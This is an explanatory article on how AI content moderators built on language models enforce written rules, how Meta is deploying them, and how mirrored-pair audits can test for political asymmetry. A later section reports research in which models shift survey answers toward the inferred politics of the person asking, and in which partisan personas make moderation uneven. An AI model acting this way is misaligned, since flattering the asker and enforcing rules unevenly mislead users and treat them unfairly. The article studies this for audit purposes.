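# Consistency and perceived legitimacy of rule enforcement by AI moderators

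## How does an AI moderator turn a written rule into a decision?

Content moderation means checking what users post on an online platform against the platform's rules, and removing, hiding or restricting the posts that break them. Large platforms have long used both paid human reviewers and software to do this. In the last few years they have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can follow instructions in ordinary language. An AI moderator is a system built on a large language model that decides whether a user's post breaks a platform's written policy.

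People on the left and on the right have often accused platforms of enforcing the rules harder against their own side. The same accusation applies to AI moderators, but it is easily confused with two other complaints about AI and politics. One is that a chatbot declines to write a joke about one politician, which is refusing a request rather than removing a post. The other is that a chatbot answers a political questionnaire the way a liberal voter would, which shows a lean in its stated opinions. Neither is enough to tell how the same model would behave as a moderator. It could apply a harassment rule evenly or unevenly whether its questionnaire answers lean left or look neutral.

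### One post, from prompt to removal

Suppose rule 4.2 of a platform's harassment policy says that users may not compare people to animals, disease or filth because of their religion, ethnicity or political affiliation, but may harshly criticise a party, its policies and its leaders. A user writes, "The Republicans on our school board are rats, and they'll chew through the budget until nothing is left."

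Before a post arrives, the platform's staff write a prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The prompt first tells the model to act as a content moderator and sort each post into one of several categories. It then gives the full policy, sometimes with sample posts that break each rule and sample posts that don't. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, gives this method its name. The model receives the policy as an instruction at the moment of decision, instead of being trained on labelled examples.

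Software then adds the user's post to the prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece. In the set-up that Palla and colleagues tested, the software allows only the names of the permitted categories as answers. If "violates 4.2" gets a probability of 0.7 and "no violation" gets 0.3, the software can either always choose the more likely label or draw at random in those proportions.

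A platform may ask the model for the rule number and a sentence of reasoning along with the label. For the school board post, the model might return a violation of 4.2 on the ground that the post compares people to rats because of their party, or no violation on the ground that it attacks officeholders over a budget. The wording of 4.2 supports either result. The model generates the reason as part of its output, so the reason can influence the label only if it comes first.

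Ordinary software, not the model, maps the label to an action, such as taking the post down, limiting its reach or queuing it for a human reviewer. The user may then get a notice that cites the rule and offers a way to appeal. The platform chooses the mapping, so two platforms with the same model and policy can still treat the same user quite differently.

### Older classifiers and guard models

The first automated moderation tools were keyword filters and lists of digital fingerprints of banned files, and small alterations defeated them. Classifiers came next. To build one for rule 4.2, a platform would have human annotators read the guidelines and label a large pile of posts as violating or not. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match those labels. For a new post it returns a score, and the platform sets thresholds on the score. As the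 Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes the practice, classifiers sort posts into those to leave up, those to take down and those to send to a person. (The Oversight Board is the body that reviews moderation decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.)

Such a classifier's weights reflect the annotators' decisions and don't contain the text of Rule 4.2. If the annotators judged the word "rats" more harshly when it referred to Democrats, the classifier would learn to do the same, and nobody could discover this by reading the policy.

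The two methods differ most clearly when a rule changes. Suppose the platform drops political affiliation from 4.2. With a classifier, it would have to relabel the old posts, which Palla and colleagues describe as often impractical, and then retrain. With policy-as-prompt, someone deletes two words and the new rule applies to the next post. But a prompt lacks the protection of a large labelled dataset, where thousands of other labels outweigh one annotator's misreading, so its wording must convey everything the policy's writers meant. When a decision is wrong, Palla and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or some interaction of the two caused the error.

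Guard models fall between classifiers and policy-as-prompt. A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained to screen text against a list of harms, such as violent crime, sexual exploitation and hate. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Developers make guard models mainly to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A platform that uses one unmodified to screen users' posts applies the developer's definition of hate, which may differ from the one in its own rules. Some guard models accept a different list of harms in the prompt, which makes them similar to policy-as-prompt.

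Real systems can mix these methods. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in earlier appeals, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). So even if such a model is given the current policy, past reviewers' habits, including any political ones, may still affect its decisions.

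### Kinds of consistency

A platform that promises consistent enforcement could mean several things by it, and a moderator can do well on one and badly on another.

Repeat consistency, the simplest kind, means that the same post gets the same decision each time it goes through the same system. A system that draws its labels at random using the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 above will give different decisions in 42% of pairs of runs. A system that always picks the more likely label will rarely do so, although tiny numerical differences between computers can still change the decision in a very close case.

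Consistency over paraphrases means that the decision stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The change can be in the post ("vermin" for "rats") or in the policy, where Palla and colleagues found that small edits can change individual verdicts while barely affecting overall accuracy. Consistency between models matters whenever a platform changes supplier. Meta had reportedly been using Google's Gemini for moderation before it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark (heise online). Such a switch can change decisions even when the rule's wording stays the same. Consistency over time can be affected by model switches, edited prompts, changing slang and software faults.

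Testing for consistency between political sides requires a mirrored pair, which is two posts that match in everything the rule mentions but take opposite political sides. Here the second post would be "The Democrats on our school board are rats", with the same ending as the first. The moderator is symmetric if it makes the same decision on both posts under the same rule.

Suppose two moderators each judge the two posts 100 times. Moderator A removes the post about Republicans every time and never removes the post about Democrats, so it has perfect repeat consistency but no symmetry. Moderator B removes each post in 60 of the 100 runs, at random. It has no political bias, but on any single run there is a 48% chance that it removes one post and leaves the other up. A and B look the same to a user whose post was removed, and they would look the same to a researcher who tested the pair once and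 happened to get a split decision from B. Always choosing the likelier label would fix B's inconsistency, because B would then remove both posts every time, but it would not fix A's bias, which is already the same on every run.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed. It differs from accuracy because users can accept or reject a removal based on whether they trust the body that made it, regardless of whether the removal was correct. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or AI carry it out, and a low error rate does not provide that oversight.

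### How far deployment has gone

Meta is moving AI moderators into everyday enforcement. In May 2025 the company wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in selected policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals from users with disabled accounts and reports to the police.

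The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June 2026, according to heise online's summary of a Financial Times report, language models had taken over more than half of all human review requests, and Meta was aiming for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Those review requests cover only the work that would otherwise have gone to a person, and older software already handled a great deal of moderation without human review.

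Meta defends the change on grounds of quality. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November 2026 company statement replying to employees' complaints about wrongful removals. Meta said that in its latest tests, the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations. Both figures had already appeared in the June report, so the "latest" tests may not be very recent.

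If the figures are right, they show a real improvement. But they are relative, so readers can't work out how often the models are wrong without knowing how many mistakes humans make. The figures also aren't broken down by rule, language or political side, and an average can improve while one side's treatment gets worse. Suppose human reviewers would make 1,000 mistakes on a batch of posts, 500 on each side's. A model that made 13 percent fewer would make 870. That could be 435 for each side, or it could be 270 for one and 600 for the other, which would leave the second side worse off than under human review.

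Meta's more detailed published results don't fill this gap, because they come from areas where politics seldom matters, while disputes about political bias mostly concern hate, harassment and incitement. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught before, more than double the detections of adult sexual solicitation with over 60% fewer mistakes, and an 80% drop in user reports of impersonated public figures. According to the same page, Meta tests a system by comparing its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but if those reviewers shared a political lean, a model that copied it would score well.

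Meta's regular statistics have similar limits. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, roughly the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These are worldwide averages, and precision covers only the posts that Meta acted on. A moderator that removed only genuine violations by one party's supporters and ignored every violation by the other's would have a precision of 100%.

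Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms was removed by mistake in late 2025. The figure sounds low because the denominator is everything users posted in a quarter, which is hundreds of billions of items. At the 0.1% ceiling, 200 million of every 200 billion posts would be wrongly removed. The same page says that a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, a lapse that a quarterly average would largely hide. Meta also says it has begun to use AI to help measure how much violating content is on its platforms. If the measuring model and the enforcing model miss the same violations, the statistics will leave them out.

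Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Outsiders would need the same kind of openness to see how the results differ by political side.

Palla and colleagues tested the method outside Meta. With moderators from a large music service, they assembled 2,115 texts in which users describe a playlist they want software to make. They put the policy descriptions in a prompt and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, sort the texts into categories such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and "not violating". The researchers stress that the experiment does not represent a system in production. It is also a borderline case of moderation, because playlist requests go to a machine rather than to other users, so rejecting one is closer to a chatbot's refusal than to the removal of a post.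 The researchers write that in content moderation more broadly, as of early 2025, human moderators work with language models and oversee them.

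## How can one test whether a rule is applied equally to both political sides?

A mirrored-pair audit can test whether a rule is applied equally because the tester controls what both sides write. Without that control, if a platform removed 6% of left-wing posts and 4% of right-wing posts, the gap could come from the moderator or from what people on each side had written. Meta's published error figures can't answer the question because they don't separate the two sides, and separating them would leave the same ambiguity.

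### Building the pairs

The tester starts with a single rule, such as rule 4.2, the ban on comparing people to animals, disease or filth, because a moderator can apply one rule evenly and another unevenly. The tester then needs posts that range from clear violations to clearly permitted criticism, with plenty in between. The tester learns little from the clear cases, because almost any moderator will leave up "I disagree with the Republican budget" and the same sentence about the Democratic budget. Most of the information comes from borderline posts like the one about the school board.

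The tester can write these posts or collect them from a real platform. Real posts contain the slang and in-jokes that moderators face, though they are harder to rewrite for the other political side. Changing "Republicans" to "Democrats" is easy, but a post about red hats and a particular senator needs several changes at once, and each requires judgement.

The tester also has to say whether "side" refers to the target of a post or to its author. In "The Republicans on our school board are rats", the target is on the right and the author is probably on the left. A moderator that removes more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans is therefore protecting the left as a target and restricting the right as authors. The example below counts by target.

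Next, reviewers from both sides read the rule and each pair of posts, and say whether the rule applies equally to both posts. A pair should need approval from a majority of the left-wing reviewers and a majority of the right-wing ones. With a single overall vote, a pool that was two-thirds liberal could approve pairs that most conservatives reject. The two groups will sometimes agree. In research that Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how chatbots discussed contentious topics.

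Finally, the moderator judges every post several times, using the platform's real policy text and settings. It should see each post alone, because a model that saw both posts in one prompt could compare them and even out its decisions, which it could not do on a live platform.

### Counting the decisions

Suppose an audit of 500 pairs gives these (invented) results, with one decision per post:

| | Flagged the post with a right-wing target | Did not flag it |
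|---|---|---|
| **Flagged the post with a left-wing target** | 210 | 40 |
| **Did not flag it** | 22 | 228 |

The moderator flagged 250 of the 500 posts with a left-wing target, a flag rate of 50%, and 232 of those with a right-wing target, a flag rate of 46.4%. The asymmetry is

(b − c) / n

where b is the number of pairs in which the moderator flagged only the post with the left-wing target, c is the number in which it flagged only the other one, and n is the number of pairs. Here that is (40 − 22) / 500, or 3.6 percentage points. The 438 pairs that got matching decisions cancel out, because they add equally to both flag rates.

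McNemar's test measures how likely a symmetric moderator, one with no lean, would be to produce a gap this large by chance. For such a moderator, each of the 62 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way. With a 40–22 split, and without a continuity correction (a small adjustment for using a smooth curve to approximate whole counts), the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c) = 324/62, or about 5.2. This gives a p-value of about 0.02, so a symmetric moderator would show a gap at least this large about 2% of the time. The test suits any comparison in which each item gets two yes-or-no results. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare prompts for sorting software bug reports.

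Comparing each post with its own mirror makes the test more sensitive, because posts vary widely in how nasty they are and the pairing removes that variation. Treating the same results as two unrelated samples of 500 posts would give a p-value of about 0.25, and the analyst would probably conclude that the two sides were treated equally.

The p-value is a poor guide to the size of the lean, though. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 points, so the true asymmetry could be trivial or fairly serious. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would extend about 7 points either way and include zero. A null result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of symmetry. A platform that wants to claim symmetry should first decide what gap it would tolerate, then test enough pairs for the whole interval to fit within that limit. If split decisions are as common as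 they are here, a 2-point limit requires about 1,200 pairs, even if the observed gap is zero.

The flag rates need publishing alongside the asymmetry, since a moderator that never flags anything has an asymmetry of zero.

### Why identical posts need repeated runs

Some of the 62 split pairs may have split only because the moderator is erratic. To find out how many, the tester has to resubmit the same posts and see how often the decision changes.

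It can change quite often. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under nominally identical conditions. The runs disagreed on 94 records, of which the first run alone kept 39 and the second alone kept 55. Put those numbers into the formula and the model has an asymmetry of 1.4 points against itself, with nothing swapped. (McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so it would not have raised an alarm at the usual 5% level.)

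Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its output, reduces the variation in repeated verdicts but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models comparing pairs of answers at temperature 1 reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average. Many questions produced no reversals, while the verdicts on others were close to a coin toss. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that on similar tasks at temperature zero, variation ranged from 0.13% for the steadiest model to 5–10% for the least steady. It reached about 40% on close calls, which are the kind of cases a good set of mirrored pairs contains.

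Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. In *BELLS-O* (2026), which covers content-moderation systems, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points across five runs, but this doesn't rule out changes in individual decisions.

Simple algebra shows how noise affects the audit. Let p be the probability that the moderator flags the first post of a pair and q the probability that it flags the second. In a single run, the moderator flags exactly one of the two posts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same post disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first post and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two disagreement probabilities from the probability that exactly one post is flagged leaves (p − q)².

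With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the mirrored posts get different decisions 50% of the time and identical posts 49% of the time, so a 10-point lean raises the rate by only 1 point. For this reason, *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on bias audits of medical AI, warns that a rate of changed decisions no higher than the noise is not evidence that there is no effect. The signed measure (b − c)/n has an expected value of p − q, the full 10 points, because random splits add equally to b and c, though noise still makes the estimate less precise.

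Repeated runs also give a better estimate for each pair. The tester can calculate the share of runs in which the moderator flagged each post, subtract one share from the other within each pair, and average the differences. Five runs of 500 pairs produce 5,000 decisions, but the confidence interval must be based on the 500 pairs.

A common alternative is to take the majority decision over three runs, as the bug-report study did, but this can exaggerate or shrink a difference in how the two sides are treated. If the moderator flags one post 60% of the time and its mirror 40%, the majority decision flags them about 65% and 35% of the time, which widens the gap from 20 points to about 30. If the moderator flags them 95% and 85% of the time, the majority decision flags them about 99% and 94% of the time, which roughly halves the gap. If the live platform judges each post once, its users experience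 the single-run rates.

Reruns don't capture all the noise, because swapping a party's name changes the text, and models react somewhat to any change in text. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of a swap with that of paraphrases that alter a similar proportion of the words. If replacing "rats" with "vermin" changes as many decisions as replacing "Republicans" with "Democrats", a count of changed decisions isn't enough to show a political effect.

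*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used such controls to test how seven models analyse international conflicts. Each scenario came in two versions, with the aggressor and the target swapped. For comparison, the researchers included fictional countries and real ones with no salient recent conflict. They also found that rewording only the opening sentence produced substantial differences between answers. On a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the difference caused by rewording for countries in conflict or tension, and 0.57 for the control countries. A moderation audit could similarly use two made-up parties as a control.

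### One average can hide two opposite leans

Suppose half of the 500 pairs concern immigration and half concern guns. On immigration, the moderator flags only the post with the left-wing target in 34 pairs and only the other post in 4, an asymmetry of 12 points. On guns, the counts are 6 and 18, an asymmetry of 4.8 points in the opposite direction. These add up to the 40 and 22 in the table, but the overall asymmetry of 3.6 points is not accurate for either topic. If the 18 had been 36, the overall asymmetry would have been zero, and the moderator would have looked fair despite the asymmetry on each topic.

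Real results vary this much by topic. In the test by Abboud and colleagues, two Qwen models from China scored 1.63 and 2.43 points worse on scenarios involving China than on the other conflict and tension pairs. The gap was at most 0.55 points for the other models.

An audit should report results by topic, using topics chosen before anyone sees the data. It should also correct for the number of comparisons, because with 20 topics and a 5% significance threshold, a perfectly symmetric moderator will fail on one topic on average.

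### When the two posts are not really mirrors

If a hate-speech rule protects people on the basis of immigration status but not gun ownership, a moderator that follows it exactly will flag "immigrants are parasites" but not "gun owners are parasites," even though the two may look like a fair left–right pair. People may reasonably object to the rule, but that is a complaint about its writers, not the moderator, so such pairs don't belong in the asymmetry figure. The tester can avoid them by swapping groups within one protected category, such as one party for another or one religion for another.

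Rules against misinformation cause a different problem, because the swap can turn a true statement into a false one. A court may have found that one governor took bribes, while the same claim about another governor is made up. Hypothetical cases don't fully solve this. Abboud and colleagues set their scenarios in the future so that the scenarios couldn't match real events, but Qwen3.5-122B still rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. Explicitly telling models to accept the premise reduced the unequal treatment for three of the seven models. Mirrored pairs work best for rules on harassment or threats, where the truth of a claim usually matters less.

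Swapping group names can also change a post's historical associations. A post that calls Jews rats echoes Nazi propaganda, so a moderator might sensibly treat it as more dangerous than the same post about Methodists, even though the rule covers both religions. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that real country names carry such associations, which their fictional controls can't fully separate from bias. Swapping can also produce a post that nobody would write. "Go back to your own country" makes sense as an attack on some groups but is odd when aimed at others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tests commercial moderation services, swaps group names in both artificial sentences and real posts, and notes that the extra context in real posts interacts with the swapped word.

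Swapping "Democrats" and "Republicans" in simple insults gives clear results, but only about a small part of political speech. Pairs of posts that cover more of what people argue about match less closely, which makes it easier to object that the two posts were not equivalent.

### Templates, real posts and human labels

One method uses templates to generate sentences that differ only in the group they name. Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence patterns and ran the resulting 6,764 sentences through OpenAI's moderation filter for each of many groups, including liberals and conservatives. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, with 7,668 hateful sentences each. Any systematic difference in scores between groups must come from the group's name. But thousands of sentences built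 from 19 patterns provide much less evidence than thousands of independent sentences would, and few of them resemble what users write.

Fasching and Lelkes also gave the models no definition of hate speech, to see how each model understood the term on its own. That is a reasonable question, but a different one from whether an AI moderator applies a platform's written rule evenly.

Some template tests use a forced choice, which can exaggerate a small lean. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed models two sentences that differed only in the party or leader and asked which was more logically plausible. They varied the order and ran each prompt three times. The American Democrats received 600 positive associations and the Republicans 48. But a model that found one sentence only slightly more plausible could pick it every time. A moderator that judges posts separately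 might still make the same decision on both.

A sample of real posts from each side shows how the moderator treats the material it receives. But the two samples differ in content, so a gap in flag rates may reflect different rates of rule-breaking. Such samples are probably most useful as sources for mirrored pairs.

The remaining option is to have people label real posts and then compare the moderator's errors on each side. This can catch errors that mirrored pairs miss, because a moderator that wrongly removes both posts of every pair still treats the two sides the same. But, like Meta's comparison with its own reviewers, it can't detect a political lean that the moderator shares with the labellers.

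### The laboratories' tests of chatbots

AI companies have used paired prompts to test how chatbots respond to political requests, which is different from moderating posts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, most of them American. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for one in favour of the Republican policy. A grading model then compares the two responses. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

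These percentages don't measure which side was favoured. In Anthropic's technical description of the test, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and the score counts only the last of these. In the notation above, the score is roughly 1 − (b + c)/n. Llama 4's uneven pairs could all have favoured one side or been split equally between the two.

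Grading is a further source of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, including its own, and GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time on a subsample. Most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request. Grading is easier in an audit of a moderator, since anyone can see whether the moderator flagged a post.

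OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a looser design that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model scores each response from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (better) than their predecessors, and that charged liberal prompts made models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

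That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative prompts aren't closely matched. One of the liberal examples refers to "racist border militarization" and dying children, while its conservative counterpart calls for using the military against an invasion. If the liberal prompts were more provocative, a model with no political lean could show the same difference.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of pairs. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to argue for and against paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan. A judge then used a list of 38 manipulation techniques to look for differences in framing. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for consistency and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%. A stricter judge with more things to look for will find more differences, and Obama's and Reagan's records justify some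 differences between essays about them, so these scores don't show that chatbots became much less even-handed after Anthropic's test.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

Tests of this kind assume that the test itself doesn't affect the result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, give good reason to doubt this for political questionnaires. In April 2026 they put survey questions to six models, sometimes preceded by a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 500 most partisan questions, they measured the distance between the models' answers and those of Democratic and Republican respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. The conservative introduction moved answers an average of 0.081 towards the Republicans, while a matching progressive introduction moved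 them only 0.010 towards the Democrats.

The progressive introduction had less room to shift the answers, which explains at least part of the difference. With no introduction, the models were already closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The progressive introduction raised this to 85–93%, and the conservative one cut it to 14–43%. Counted this way, the ratio is closer to three or four to one than eight to one, so its size depends a good deal on the measure. The direction of the difference is solid, though, since it was the same in all six models and held in repeated runs.

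Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that models infer who is asking and adapt their answers to that person. When the person asking gave no introduction, and the researchers asked the models which answer that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they usually described a researcher or pollster. The models may also treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers argue that this can't fully explain the results, but accept that it probably contributes.

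None of this shows that AI moderators favour either side, because the models were giving opinions on survey questions, not applying a rule to decide whether to remove a post. The eightfold difference also does not carry over to moderation, where users do not have to identify themselves as conservative or progressive to get a decision.

An audit seems to measure a model together with its prompt. A prompt that reads like an academic study might produce a different asymmetry from the platform's own prompt, so the tester should use the platform's. The tester could also run the same mirrored pairs with the prompt describing a conservative platform, a progressive one and neither, and then with different political details in the author's profile. Some evidence suggests that such cues can matter in moderation. When Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*,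 told models to adopt different political personas, overall accuracy barely changed, but the personas differed in how readily they labelled content harmful.

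## What have audits of AI moderators found?

Researchers have told models to judge posts as a left-wing or right-wing person would, compared several moderation systems on the same sentences, and swapped the targets of sentences in tasks that resemble moderation. This work shows fairly clearly that a model's decisions can depend on who a post attacks, and that different models have different thresholds for flagging posts. It is much less clear which way a current AI moderator leans, if at all. No published audit appears to have run mirrored posts about Democrats and Republicans through a 2026 model under a real platform's policy.

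### Models told to judge as a partisan would

Civelli and colleagues prompted models to adopt personas, which are short character descriptions. They started with 200,000 invented personas, such as "a graduate student advocating for fair working conditions and organizing protests". Six openly available models answered the Political Compass Test as these personas. The test uses 62 questions to place a person on an economic left–right scale and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, the researchers picked sets of 400 personas with extreme results and had the model judge the same material as each persona.

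Three of the models judged 10,000 texts, some of them hate speech against groups such as Muslims or women, and the other three judged 458 memes. For five of the six, average accuracy with personas was within 1.3 percentage points of accuracy without them. The exception, a small Qwen model that reads images, lost 6.5 points. Personas affected flag rates more. Llama-3.1-70B, a large model from Meta, flagged 36.7% of the texts when given economically left, socially libertarian personas and 31.5% when given economically right, authoritarian ones. Its accuracy was nearly the same for both groups of personas, at 77.9% and 78.9% respectively.

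The three text models also classified 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. The dataset labels all these posts as hateful, so a higher flag rate here means fewer misses. The table gives the share of posts each model flagged.

| Model | Target of the post | Left personas | Right personas | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 1.54 |
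| Qwen2.5-32B | Democrats | 49.8% | 44.4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Republicans | 45.1% | 51.4% | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 |

The odds of a flag are the share of posts flagged divided by the share not flagged. For Llama-3.1-70B's flags on hate against Democrats, the odds are 64.9/35.1, or about 1.85, with left personas and 49.0/51.0, or about 0.96, with right personas. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.92. A ratio of 1 would mean that left and right personas flagged equally often, and a ratio below 1, as with hate against Republicans, means that right personas flagged more. The odds ratio here is larger than the ratio of the shares flagged, which is the comparison most people have in mind. Left personas flagged 1.32 times as many of the posts about Democrats as right personas did.

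The smallest model was stricter when given a left-wing persona, whichever party the post attacked. The two larger models were stricter about attacks on the persona's own side. Personas on the same side agreed with each other more than with those on the other side. For Llama-3.1-70B on the political posts, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.58 between personas on the same side and 0.41 between personas on opposite sides.

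These numbers measure how the model behaves when someone assigns it a persona. The researchers report no persona-free flag rates for the political posts, so the numbers don't show how the model leans without one. The 64.9% for Democrats and the 55.5% for Republicans come from different posts, and one set may be nastier, so the gap doesn't show that the model protects Democrats.

The prompt matters even more to the interpretation, because it instructed the model to reflect the persona's likely values and biases and to decide whether the persona would consider the text hate speech. A model that gave partisan answers was therefore following instructions. The larger models' stronger partisanship may mostly be better role-playing, and if real partisans differ by more than 16 points on such posts, the model understated the difference. Because every political post was labeled hateful, the test couldn't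 detect the wrongful removal of permitted criticism, which many users complain about.

Gianluca Demartini, one of the researchers, said in a University of Queensland statement (2026) that moderation outputs "reflect embedded ideological biases". His claim goes further than the experiment, which is better evidence that an instruction in the prompt can make enforcement partisan with little effect on overall accuracy.

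How easily this happens probably depends on the model's training. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim) compared "uncensored" models, which have had little safety training, with models that have had more, again using political personas to detect hate speech. The models with more safety training were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas influenced them less. So the gaps in the table shouldn't be assumed to apply to a commercial model with different training, especially a newer one. Llama 4 and later Qwen releases have superseded all three of the text models.

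### Seven systems, the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes tested how much moderation systems differ from one another, without assigning personas. They built about 960,000 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most sentences then added a call for action, which ranged from vague hostility to extermination. They also used about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

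The seven systems were of three types. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints are services built only to screen text. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 are general-purpose language models, which the researchers prompted to rate each text for hate speech. Google's Perspective API is an older kind of classifier that scores toxicity.

The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Scores differed least between systems for groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender, and most for groups defined by education, class or special interests, such as animal rights activists. They also differed widely for some political targets. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 with Mistral's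 endpoint, 0.646 with DeepSeek V3, 0.538 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.417 with OpenAI's endpoint.

Positive sentences produced even larger gaps. Praise for "alt-right members" scored 0.957 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.000 on GPT-4o. The researchers think Mistral's system reacts to the name of the group, while OpenAI's endpoint reacts more to what is said about it. The first approach would remove harmless posts, and the second might leave up a compliment that contains a slur.

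The scores exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because they don't all measure the same thing. An endpoint's score is its confidence that a text breaks a rule, while the general-purpose models rated severity from 1 to 10. Systems also use different thresholds for flagging a text. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags a text from about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63. For "woke people", OpenAI's average of 0.417 and Mistral's of 0.943 are both above those thresholds, so the two endpoints may have agreed on more flags than the scores suggest, though the averages alone don't show how many.

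Random variation doesn't explain the differences between systems. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, ten times each, with the four general-purpose models. Each model's decisions were almost perfectly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) above 0.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that personas change a model's decisions, because none of the ten prompts was designed to make the model take a side. Most of the sentences were also blatant, and a model that is consistent on "they need to be exterminated" may be less consistent on a less explicit comment, such as one calling school board members rats.

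None of these results measure symmetry, and although the 125 groups include both Democrats and Republicans, the paper doesn't directly compare the two. It reports that ideological groups as a category averaged 0.557, compared with 0.786 for race. That gap isn't necessarily a fault, since many definitions of hate speech cover race but don't list political belief. Fasching and Lelkes use one such definition, though they didn't give it to the models.

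Newer versions have replaced all four general-purpose models, so the individual scores are mostly out of date, but the size of the gaps between them suggests how much changing suppliers could matter.

### Swapping the target without a persona

The oldest audit comes closest to directly testing whether AI moderators treat political parties equally. Rozado, as quoted by TechStory, reports that OpenAI's moderation filter was more permissive of negative comments about conservatives and Republicans than of the same comments about liberals and Democrats. The Manhattan Institute, which published the report, dates the test to January 2023 and describes the filter as a GPT-family model that OpenAI trained to detect violations of its content policy.

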